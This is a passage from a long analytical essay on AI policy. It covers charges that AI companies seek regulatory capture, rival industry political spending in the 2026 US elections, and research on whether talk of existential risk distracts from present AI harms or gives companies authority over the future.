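The study is small and records what experts believed, so its counts don't measure how well any of these methods works. Still, warnings about AGI would matter most in agenda-setting, because a company doesn't need to write a law if it can decide what the law is about. The forum post *AGI Hype* argues that the industry does best if governments write rules for AGI and AGI never arrives, because companies can then sell ordinary AI with few restrictions. The post calls the effect on the industry "unclear" if AGI does arrive. Its argument assumes that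 rules for AGI take the place of other rules, though a legislature can pass both.

### Rival money in the 2026 elections

The industry's political spending shows how divided it is. Leading the Future, a network of political funds, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The network planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (February 2026).

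Anthropic backs the other side. In February it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wants more transparency from AI companies, export controls on AI chips and no pre-emption without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). It gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the group can't use either gift to influence any candidate's election. But if Anthropic pays for the group's educational work, the group can save its other donations for elections. Election records show that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

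The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in New York's Democratic primary for Congress in June. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

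After that, the funds became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI funds' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. Its biggest bet on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, points out that funds from both industries won races where their candidates were always going to win, and that most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

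The defenders are therefore only partly right that industry money mostly opposes safety laws. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In the Bores race, the side that wanted regulation spent more. Critics can reasonably object to an AI company paying for the campaign to regulate AI. But if strict rules were simply good for the leading companies, OpenAI's president would have little reason to fund opposition to those rules.

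### The charge from the right

Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast executives who call for regulation as bootleggers hoping for a cartel of government-approved companies, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. His firm invests in start-ups, so such a cartel would hurt it, but so would many good safety laws. A critic could therefore call him a bootlegger too, because he stands to gain from opposing regulation.

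In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was responsible for a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes another post in which he said the company wanted to bring in AI regulation "through Blue states like California". Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but it doesn't address competition among the large companies.

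Erickson made a more detailed version of this argument in September 2026. He argues that audits are a fixed cost that suits large companies, whereas legal liability grows with the harm a product does and would cost Anthropic a significant amount. He notes that Amodei called for audits in his September essay but didn't mention product liability. He also expects that if Congress requires approval for large models, Anthropic will get it and start-ups won't. He thinks Meta would be especially exposed because it releases open models that compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

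He also points out that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund much of the movement to regulate AI companies, both invested in Anthropic. This is a conflict of interest, and readers of a supposedly independent report should know about it. But both men were funding AI safety work years before Anthropic was founded in 2021, so their investments can't be what first persuaded them to support it.

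### The charge from the left

Critics on the left usually want more regulation but object to letting companies design it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karpf makes the most careful case. He believes Amodei is sincere and calls his September proposals "potentially good ideas" in the abstract, but objects that they all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. He focuses on embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it, and that the supervisors' findings matter because the government can impose heavy fines.

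Karpf then asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will probably come from people who have also invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much, they will be working beside better-paid people who do the same job, and will eventually apply to Anthropic themselves. An evaluator who hopes to be hired has a reason not to annoy the company. Karpf expects the industry to capture its evaluators in either case.

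Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Karpf also doubts the independence of METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

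The Enron comparison supports only part of this. American law already required companies like Enron to have an outside auditor, and government regulators oversaw the accounts. The main weakness was that Enron chose and paid its auditor, Andersen. If so, a law that makes evaluators compulsory won't be enough unless it also changes who picks and pays them.

There is good evidence that such changes help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings.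 These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Measuring pollution is much easier than judging whether an AI is safe, but the incentives are similar.

Anthropic's June proposal for independent, assigned evaluators had gone partway towards such a scheme, and it included government authority to block risky models. So Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. He is right about the arrangement Anthropic began in September, because it was voluntary and not backed by a regulator.

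### Would slowing down together be a cartel?

The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. If two carmakers agreed to stop improving their engines, they would probably be breaking it. AI companies that agreed to limit the capability of their models could be breaking it too, even if they did so for safety. Amodei acknowledged this in September and wrote that it would help if the U.S. government could "mediate or at least enable these discussions".

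Sacks replied on 18 September in a post that Erickson quotes: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." He also said that METR was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Karpf had made nearly the same complaint from the left a day earlier.

Sacks has a point about the danger of collusion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using joint research on pollution controls to hide an agreement to delay them. The companies settled without admitting it. AI companies that meet to discuss how fast to advance could likewise agree on something that suits them, such as spending less on research while keeping prices high.

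But if each company would slow down only when the others did, antitrust law could prevent a precaution that all of them and the public would prefer. It would be safer for a government agency to set, publish and enforce a limit, because the companies then wouldn't need a private agreement. The limit might still protect the leading companies from competition, but outsiders could see it and challenge it.

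### When the government acted against the companies

Events in 2026 suggest that Anthropic had not captured its regulators. On 10 June Amodei asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in his company's dominance. Two days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers didn't get them back until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the executive order behind the government's testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement.

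This came after Trump's February order to stop using Anthropic's technology. A regulator that pulls a company's best products off the market is not serving that company. Anthropic may still have tried to capture the government and failed, and licensing could also help the largest developers later, because they can afford lawyers and already know the officials. But the withdrawal shows that a company can't choose which powers a frightened government will use. An executive who wanted only to keep out competitors would take a large risk by telling officials that his own products were dangerous.

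### Who enforces the White House accord?

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that nobody with legal power enforces, though Trump called it morally binding. Mascellino describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines of 31 December for forming the internal teams, hiring the auditors and announcing a timetable for technical controls, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards in place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

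Karpf's objection fits this arrangement better than it fits anything Amodei has proposed. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. The companies can show that they are acting responsibly and may delay a stricter law. The public gains if the auditors find problems and the boards fix them, but outsiders may have no way to tell whether that happens.

The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Eleven days earlier Sacks had warned about a cartel, yet the accord has the companies meet regularly to set common standards. He could correctly answer that sharing safety standards is different from agreeing to slow down, but both can favour the companies that take part.

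### Who would gain from Amodei's law?

Amodei's principles of 30 November would give much more power to the state. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists them:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
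3. Every frontier developer has to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build the next one.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one careless company could endanger everybody. In an essay published the same day, Altman and Brockman asked for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, observes that Altman and Brockman named no government role or means of enforcement. He thinks Amodei's second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train.

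The law would address several of the critics' objections. Amodei now says that obeying AI regulation should not protect a company from being sued, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Erickson had said this liability was missing. Amodei also wants any federal law to set mainly minimum standards, so that states can go further in most areas. Companies would then lose much of the convenience of a single national rulebook.

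Anthropic would still benefit in some ways. It already works with embedded evaluators and has adopted a 14-day waiting period, so it would have less to change than a rival that has done neither. Amodei's proposals on China include chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. These might slow a dangerous competitor, but they would also protect Anthropic's sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei on China. Since Nvidia sells chips, both men have a financial interest in the dispute, and those interests can't settle which of them is right.

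The fifth principle could help or hurt Anthropic. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. Under such thresholds, an agency would hold back a model that reached a dangerous level of ability without matching safeguards. The leading company would usually reach that level first, so its rivals could catch up while it waited. Once its model passed, however, rivals would have to build the same safeguards before their own models could pass. The effect on Anthropic would depend on how long the agency took and whether Anthropic was in the lead.

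*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Senate Democrats say AI will be a priority. But Trump could veto a bill, and a public-affairs professor whom Stanton interviewed expects him to. Amodei's proposed law therefore has no one to enforce it yet either.

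Until Congress acts, the states have the clearest safety rules for frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is about $1 million every eight minutes.

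## Does talk of AGI draw attention from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of future catastrophe reduces concern or action about the harms AI is causing now. If it is right, warnings about extinction could help AI companies by preventing laws that address those harms, even if the warnings attract no investors and lead to no favourable rules.

In spring 2023, critics began to argue often that talk of AGI draws attention from present harms. The open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction had put existential risk in the news. That June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price, who thinks the editorial was reckless, quotes its comparison of the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand".

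### What a distracted public would be worth

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after co-writing a paper on the harms of large language models. Three days after the pause letter appeared, she and her co-authors replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They complained that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" of AI, and listed the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. The complaint was a little unfair, because the letter called for watermarks to identify synthetic media, a proposal they said they agreed with. Their better point was that talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed such proposals.

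Hanna and Bender made a similar case in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. Their examples include wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers out of their wages. They accuse corporate labs of publishing pseudoscience that misdirects "regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

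Companies would gain because present harms are expensive to fix. A company that took them all seriously might have to pay artists and authors for training data, pay more to the people who label that data, collect less information about its users, test its products for bias and use less electricity. A writer in Undark argues that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice. That is true of the warning itself, but a company saves money only if it does nothing more, because acting on the warning can be costly too. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model.

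*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) extends the hypothesis beyond attention, arguing that people come to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of preventing an apocalypse. Someone who thinks that only a few rich companies can save humanity might indeed excuse harms such as copyright infringement by those companies.

### Taking the argument apart

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the hypothesis as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

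1. It increases hype and investment.
2. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
4. Political leaders aim their legislation at AI that may exist in future.

The other premise is that a discussion with these effects distracts from real harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for the causal part of the investment claim. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They add that some of the extra money could pay for work on present harms.

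They accept that AI executives are prominent in policy debates and could distract from present harms by pushing for self-regulation. But they doubt that talk of extinction gave executives this prominence, because the tobacco and energy industries also dominated debates about their products. Academics, politicians and campaigners signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside the executives.

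On the third effect, they see little sign that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. This shows that a company will respond to a present harm that embarrasses it in public, but it is weaker evidence of how companies treat harms that build up slowly and out of sight, such as energy use or poor working conditions.

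Their evidence against the fourth effect comes mainly from California and the federal government. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. The signed bills and the order are good evidence that politicians didn't stop working on present harms. The veto is weaker evidence than it looks, because California's legislators had already spent months on SB 1047 that they could have spent on present harms.

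Finally, Swoboda and colleagues reject the assumption that attention is always zero-sum, though they allow for some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms might want to spend money on removing bigoted material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would do little good. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims behind the argument are "largely unsupported".

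One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and campaigns on existential risk. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the institute has received more than $600 million for such work. Readers can check the paper's reasoning, but Uuk's employer has a stake in its conclusion. The reconstruction also requires critics to show all four effects, though they could argue without doing so that a particular hearing or grant went to extinction when it should have gone to discrimination.

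### What people think after reading about extinction

The best experimental evidence comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025). Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

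Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about immediate risks, and the third's were about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

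The figures below show how the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and a dash means they reported no estimate.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
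| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't make people think it was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first study they made people think it was more capable of that too. A frightening story about AI may make people more worried about AI in general.

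The exception is in Study 2, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a fall, since a biased hiring program may seem less important to someone who has just read about human extinction. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects were real, we would expect three or four to pass an unadjusted test by chance.

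Study 3 didn't reproduce the fall. It was the better test, because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement about a type of risk, whereas participants in Study 2 rated only one, chosen at random. But all of Study 3's participants were American, so it would have missed the effect if the headlines mainly influenced British readers.

In every group in Study 3, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They gave the two kinds of harm roughly equal scores for impact, even though existential harms threaten humanity's survival. The impact question may therefore be a crude measure, which is a reason not to rely too much on either the fall in Study 2 or its absence in Study 3.

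The experiments are strong evidence against one version of the hypothesis, in which reading about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. They can't show how talk of AGI affects legislators' time, research budgets, newspaper space or invitations to advise governments. A senator who worries about both kinds of harm may still have time for only one hearing.

### One meeting or several years

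Attention is limited within a single meeting. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that this summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI put speculative catastrophes ahead of well-documented harms. They call the result a "visibility gap".

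The summit's organisers replied that national governments and other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation, and were better placed to do so. Swoboda and colleagues add that a climate summit naturally focuses on global warming rather than local air pollution. This defence of one summit's agenda is reasonable if the other bodies actually dealt with those problems.

Over several years, however, the total amount of attention can grow. Suppose, with invented figures, that a legislature spends ten hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms. Warnings about extinction then make AI a major political subject, and the legislature spends 40 hours a year on it, half on extinction and half on present harms. Present harms now get half the share of the time but twice as many hours. To show distraction, a critic would need evidence that present harms would have received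 more than 20 hours without the warnings. That could be true, since ChatGPT might have made AI a major subject anyway.

Some people on both sides think attention spreads from one kind of risk to the other. Noema's critical essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* concedes that discussing rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, but warns that this may backfire. On the other side, Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. For instance, an independent audit might uncover both discrimination and dangerous behaviour.

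Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, has changed his mind on this question. In 2023 he said that the hype in the pause letter "makes it harder to tackle real, occurring AI harms", as Techdirt reported. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results in 2025, he wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had thought so for more than a year. He added that people campaigning on present harms and people campaigning on AGI risks had often benefited from each other politically, though they were generally unwilling to work together. Narayanan remains sceptical of warnings about superintelligence, so he had no obvious reason to concede this other than the evidence.

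### Money, searches and news

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who works on AI governance and leans towards the existential-risk side. Grunewald looked for signs that present harms had lost support after the warnings of that spring, and found few. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose. In a statistical model of the search data, more interest in existential risk was associated with less interest in copyright and more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald admits that the model can't establish causation, and most people who search for "copyright" aren't thinking about AI.

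The funding evidence is more concrete. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work focused on AI's present harms. That total is only about a third of what the Future of Life Institute received, so work on existential risk has some very rich supporters. But donors who gave money to prevent extinction might not otherwise have given it to fight discrimination, and grants made within a few months of the warnings can't show a slow change in donors' priorities.

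*Brainrot* (2026) suggests that AI companies prioritize risks that the law already covers, such as discrimination and hate speech, and risks that are easy to identify. Commercial incentives also affect which risks they study. If this is right, companies can neglect a present harm because it is hard to measure or legal, even if no one there ever mentions extinction. This explanation is plausible but still needs testing.

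News coverage doesn't fit the hypothesis well. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news articles by the risks they discussed. In North America, 50.9% covered societal risks, 32.9% covered legal risks and risks to people's rights, and 6.7% covered existential risks. Some articles covered more than one kind. The highest regional share for existential risks was 9.0%, in Europe and the Middle East. These are averages, though, so extinction could still have dominated the front pages for a few weeks, and Domínguez Hernández and colleagues say that English-language coverage amplified catastrophic risks throughout 2023.

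Since then, coverage of present harms seems to have grown. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites an OECD analysis that found increasing reports of incidents involving synthetic media, child safety, fraud and disruption to jobs.

### What federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count of what American policymakers write about. It draws on 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never became law. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, had rated how fully each document covered 24 kinds of risk.

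Only 38 of the documents mention AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the risk at the centre of most warnings about superintelligence. Threats to privacy appear in 184, fraud and manipulation in 160, and discrimination in 87. The most common subject is the security of AI systems, which appears in 332.

Some present harms do get very little attention. Environmental harm appears in 38 documents, inequality and worse jobs in 36, and the concentration of power in 21. Few of these documents go into detail. Only two of the 38 documents on environmental harm describe clear measures to deal with it, compared with ten of the 38 documents on AI pursuing its own goals.

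Critics are right that federal AI policy largely overlooks several harms that would be expensive for companies to fix. But fear of AI escaping control can hardly explain this, because the policy gives that risk so little attention too. A focus on cybersecurity is a more likely explanation.

A broader definition of catastrophic risk would support the critics' case more. Dangerous capabilities appear in 123 documents, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in 112. Many people who worry about extinction raise these subjects, but so do defence officials with no interest in AGI.

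The count also mostly leaves out general laws, so a pollution law that applies to data centres wouldn't appear unless it dealt specifically with AI. Hung and colleagues give one total for the six years, so we can't tell from their figures whether the mix changed after the warnings of 2023.

### Who gets invited

Gebru and colleagues wanted gig workers, artists and the people who filter disturbing AI outputs to have a say in AI policy. There was reason to worry that these groups would be left out. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six U.S. Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, including the one where Altman asked for licensing, and found that the participants, including 21 witnesses, "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry.

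It is harder to blame this on talk of extinction, because senators could stop discussing extinction and still fill their witness lists with executives. Two of the six hearings were about present concerns, journalism and election deepfakes. Technology executives also had plenty of influence in the Senate before AGI became a political subject. Leach cites research by Ari Waldman on more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020. Industry executives used them to present privacy as giving users control over their data, which let companies go on collecting it.

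## Does the belief give companies authority over the future?

Belief in AGI may give technology executives broader authority than testifying at a Senate hearing does. If AGI is certain to arrive and change everything, the few companies able to build it seem like the natural ones to ask what the future should be. Futures in which governments own the technology, it comes much later, or nobody builds it start to seem unrealistic and drop out of the discussion.

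This could happen without anyone lying. An executive who sincerely believes that AGI is coming may be more persuasive than a cynic, so evidence of sincerity doesn't rebut the charge. In a Noema essay quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that once people accept that AGI is inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built".

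### No alternative

A month after the 2023 statement on extinction, Morozov (2023) named this outlook "A.G.I.-ism" in *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*. Morozov, a longtime critic of Silicon Valley, thinks it is an offshoot of neoliberalism and of Margaret Thatcher's slogan that there is no alternative to the market. In his account, it repeats three neoliberal biases: that private companies outperform public bodies, that people should adapt to their circumstances instead of changing them, and that efficiency matters more than social concerns.

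Morozov's example of the first bias is Uber, which offered rides so cheap that some cities treated it as public transport. Investors covered the losses because they expected self-driving cars. The cars weren't ready in time, Uber raised its prices, and passengers who had relied on it were stuck. Morozov expects AGI companies to do the same to hospitals and welfare offices, offering subsidised services first and sending large bills later. This could happen even if nobody ever builds AGI, since a company's promises can lead a government to depend on it.

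On the second bias, he quotes Altman's worry about "the speed with which our institutions can adapt" to AI, and asks why institutions should only adapt. That is a good question for the preparedness view, because people usually talk about preparing for things nobody chooses, such as storms and earthquakes, but companies choose to build AI.

Morozov's warning about dependence is convincing whether or not AGI is possible. The link he draws between belief in AGI and neoliberalism is weaker, because much of what believers in AGI want would interfere with markets on a large scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to share out data centres, and campaigners for a stop want a treaty to ban the product. Morozov mentions a proposal for a "Manhattan Project for A.I. Safety", but rejects it because it assumes that AGI is coming, and would rather the government spent the money on culture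 and education. That is an objection to the project's goal and doesn't support the link to neoliberalism, because a Manhattan Project would be a government programme rather than a market solution.

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vast and abstract that it takes priority over all others. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate costs of data centres because, he said, people aren't set up to solve climate change together. On this reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving it, so the world should build more data centres. The argument resembles Pascal's mugging with a reward in place of a threat, and nobody has to explain how AGI would produce the benefit or how likely that is.

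The institute also argues that belief in AGI changes who counts as an expert. Nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents in whether schools use facial recognition on their children. If people believe AGI is about to transform all work, they come to see engineers as the authorities on medicine and education, and nurses and teachers only as people the change happens to.

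### Two chief executives describe the future

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines how companies might acquire this authority. It uses the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared, publicly performed vision of a desirable future that people expect a technology to bring. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the concept by studying how governments promoted nuclear power, for example in South Korea and through America's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Barkett applies it to companies, which don't answer to voters for the futures they promote.

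The study compares two essays from autumn 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about 1,000 words long and reads like a prophecy. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is about 10,000 words long and reads more like a scientific estimate. Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both:

| Move | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-exemption:** reject the role of prophet, then make prophecies | Concedes that the story won't be entirely positive, then returns to the "tremendous" upside | Dislikes leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts doubled lifespans |
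| **Teleological naturalization:** present AGI as the next step in history | Puts the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages | Writes that AI can speed up a journey towards democracy that humanity had already begun |
| **Qualified acknowledgment:** admit a problem, then explain why the optimism survives it | Admits that jobs will change, but says nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter | Lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, then predicts 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 |
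| **Implicit indispensability:** make the company seem necessary without discussing its business | Credits "we", meaning humanity, with turning melted sand into AI | Mentions Anthropic only twice, and never its competitors or revenue |

Barkett thinks the resemblance comes partly from the position the two companies share. The two men's essays work in the same way, even though their styles are very different and rivals have a reason to sound different. Barkett acknowledges that imitation and market pressure may explain some of this, and says that Amodei's contradictions are not evidence of bad faith.

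The analysis lacks a comparison with writers who don't run AI companies. I. J. Good wrote just as grandly about an ultraintelligent machine in 1965, and he had no company to promote. If academics and novelists make the same four moves when they write hopefully about AI, a chief executive's position can't be the main cause. Barkett points out that no other company is in quite the same position as these two, but essays by outsiders would be easy to find.

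Some of the examples are also weaker than others. Amodei's rejection of prophecy does fit poorly with what follows it. But in Altman's supposed self-exemption, he only admits that there are risks, which would fit the third move equally well. The Amodei passage about where humanity was heading is poor evidence that he thinks AGI is inevitable, because it concerns democracy and the rule of law and begins "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". The fourth move is hard to test at all, because a chief executive can be read as advertising his company if he praises it and as making it seem indispensable if he leaves it out.

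Barkett acknowledges that a close reading of two texts can show what their writers attempted but not whether they persuaded readers. Barkett also cites research finding that the public, particularly in poorer countries, cares more about precaution, fair distribution and local control than the essays' writers do. If so, many people can still imagine other futures, though they may have little power to bring them about.

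The two essays are also from 2024, and both are mainly about AI's benefits. Barkett says they leave out futures in which AGI development goes at a different pace. Amodei's essays of September and November 2026 are about such futures, so anyone repeating the study would have to explain the change. A critic could reply that a company is still proposing the pace.

### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The "deep hype" paper identifies nine kinds of uncertainty about AGI, including what the word means, when AGI will arrive, who will govern it and whether it will kill everyone. Each helps to sustain the promise of AGI. A company can't easily miss a target that nobody has defined, and both hope and fear make AGI seem important.

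One of the paper's better examples is Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers a system of identity and payments for a world full of AI. Altman is selling a remedy for a problem that OpenAI may help to create. This shows how the same person can end up designing both the technology and society's response to it, though it doesn't show that Altman exaggerates the problem.

Barkett leaves open whether Altman and Amodei are right about AGI, whereas Belsunces Gonçalves treats AGI as infeasible. Barkett puts at least part of the blame on the companies' position, while Belsunces Gonçalves blames venture capital and "cyberlibertarians", who think technology brings freedom and that democratic regulation gets in the way. Belsunces Gonçalves's explanation fits Marc Andreessen well, but the paper also counts Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton among the cyberlibertarians who warn of extinction.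 Both want much stricter limits on AI companies, so a political programme that includes both Andreessen and Yudkowsky can't contain much of a shared position on regulation.

### A eugenic inheritance, or a conspiracy theory?

Other critics trace the companies' authority to the beliefs of the people who first wanted AGI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres group seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres say that the project of building AGI descends from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics through these movements. They argue that eugenicists' prejudices survive in it, that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that the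 project's leaders use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

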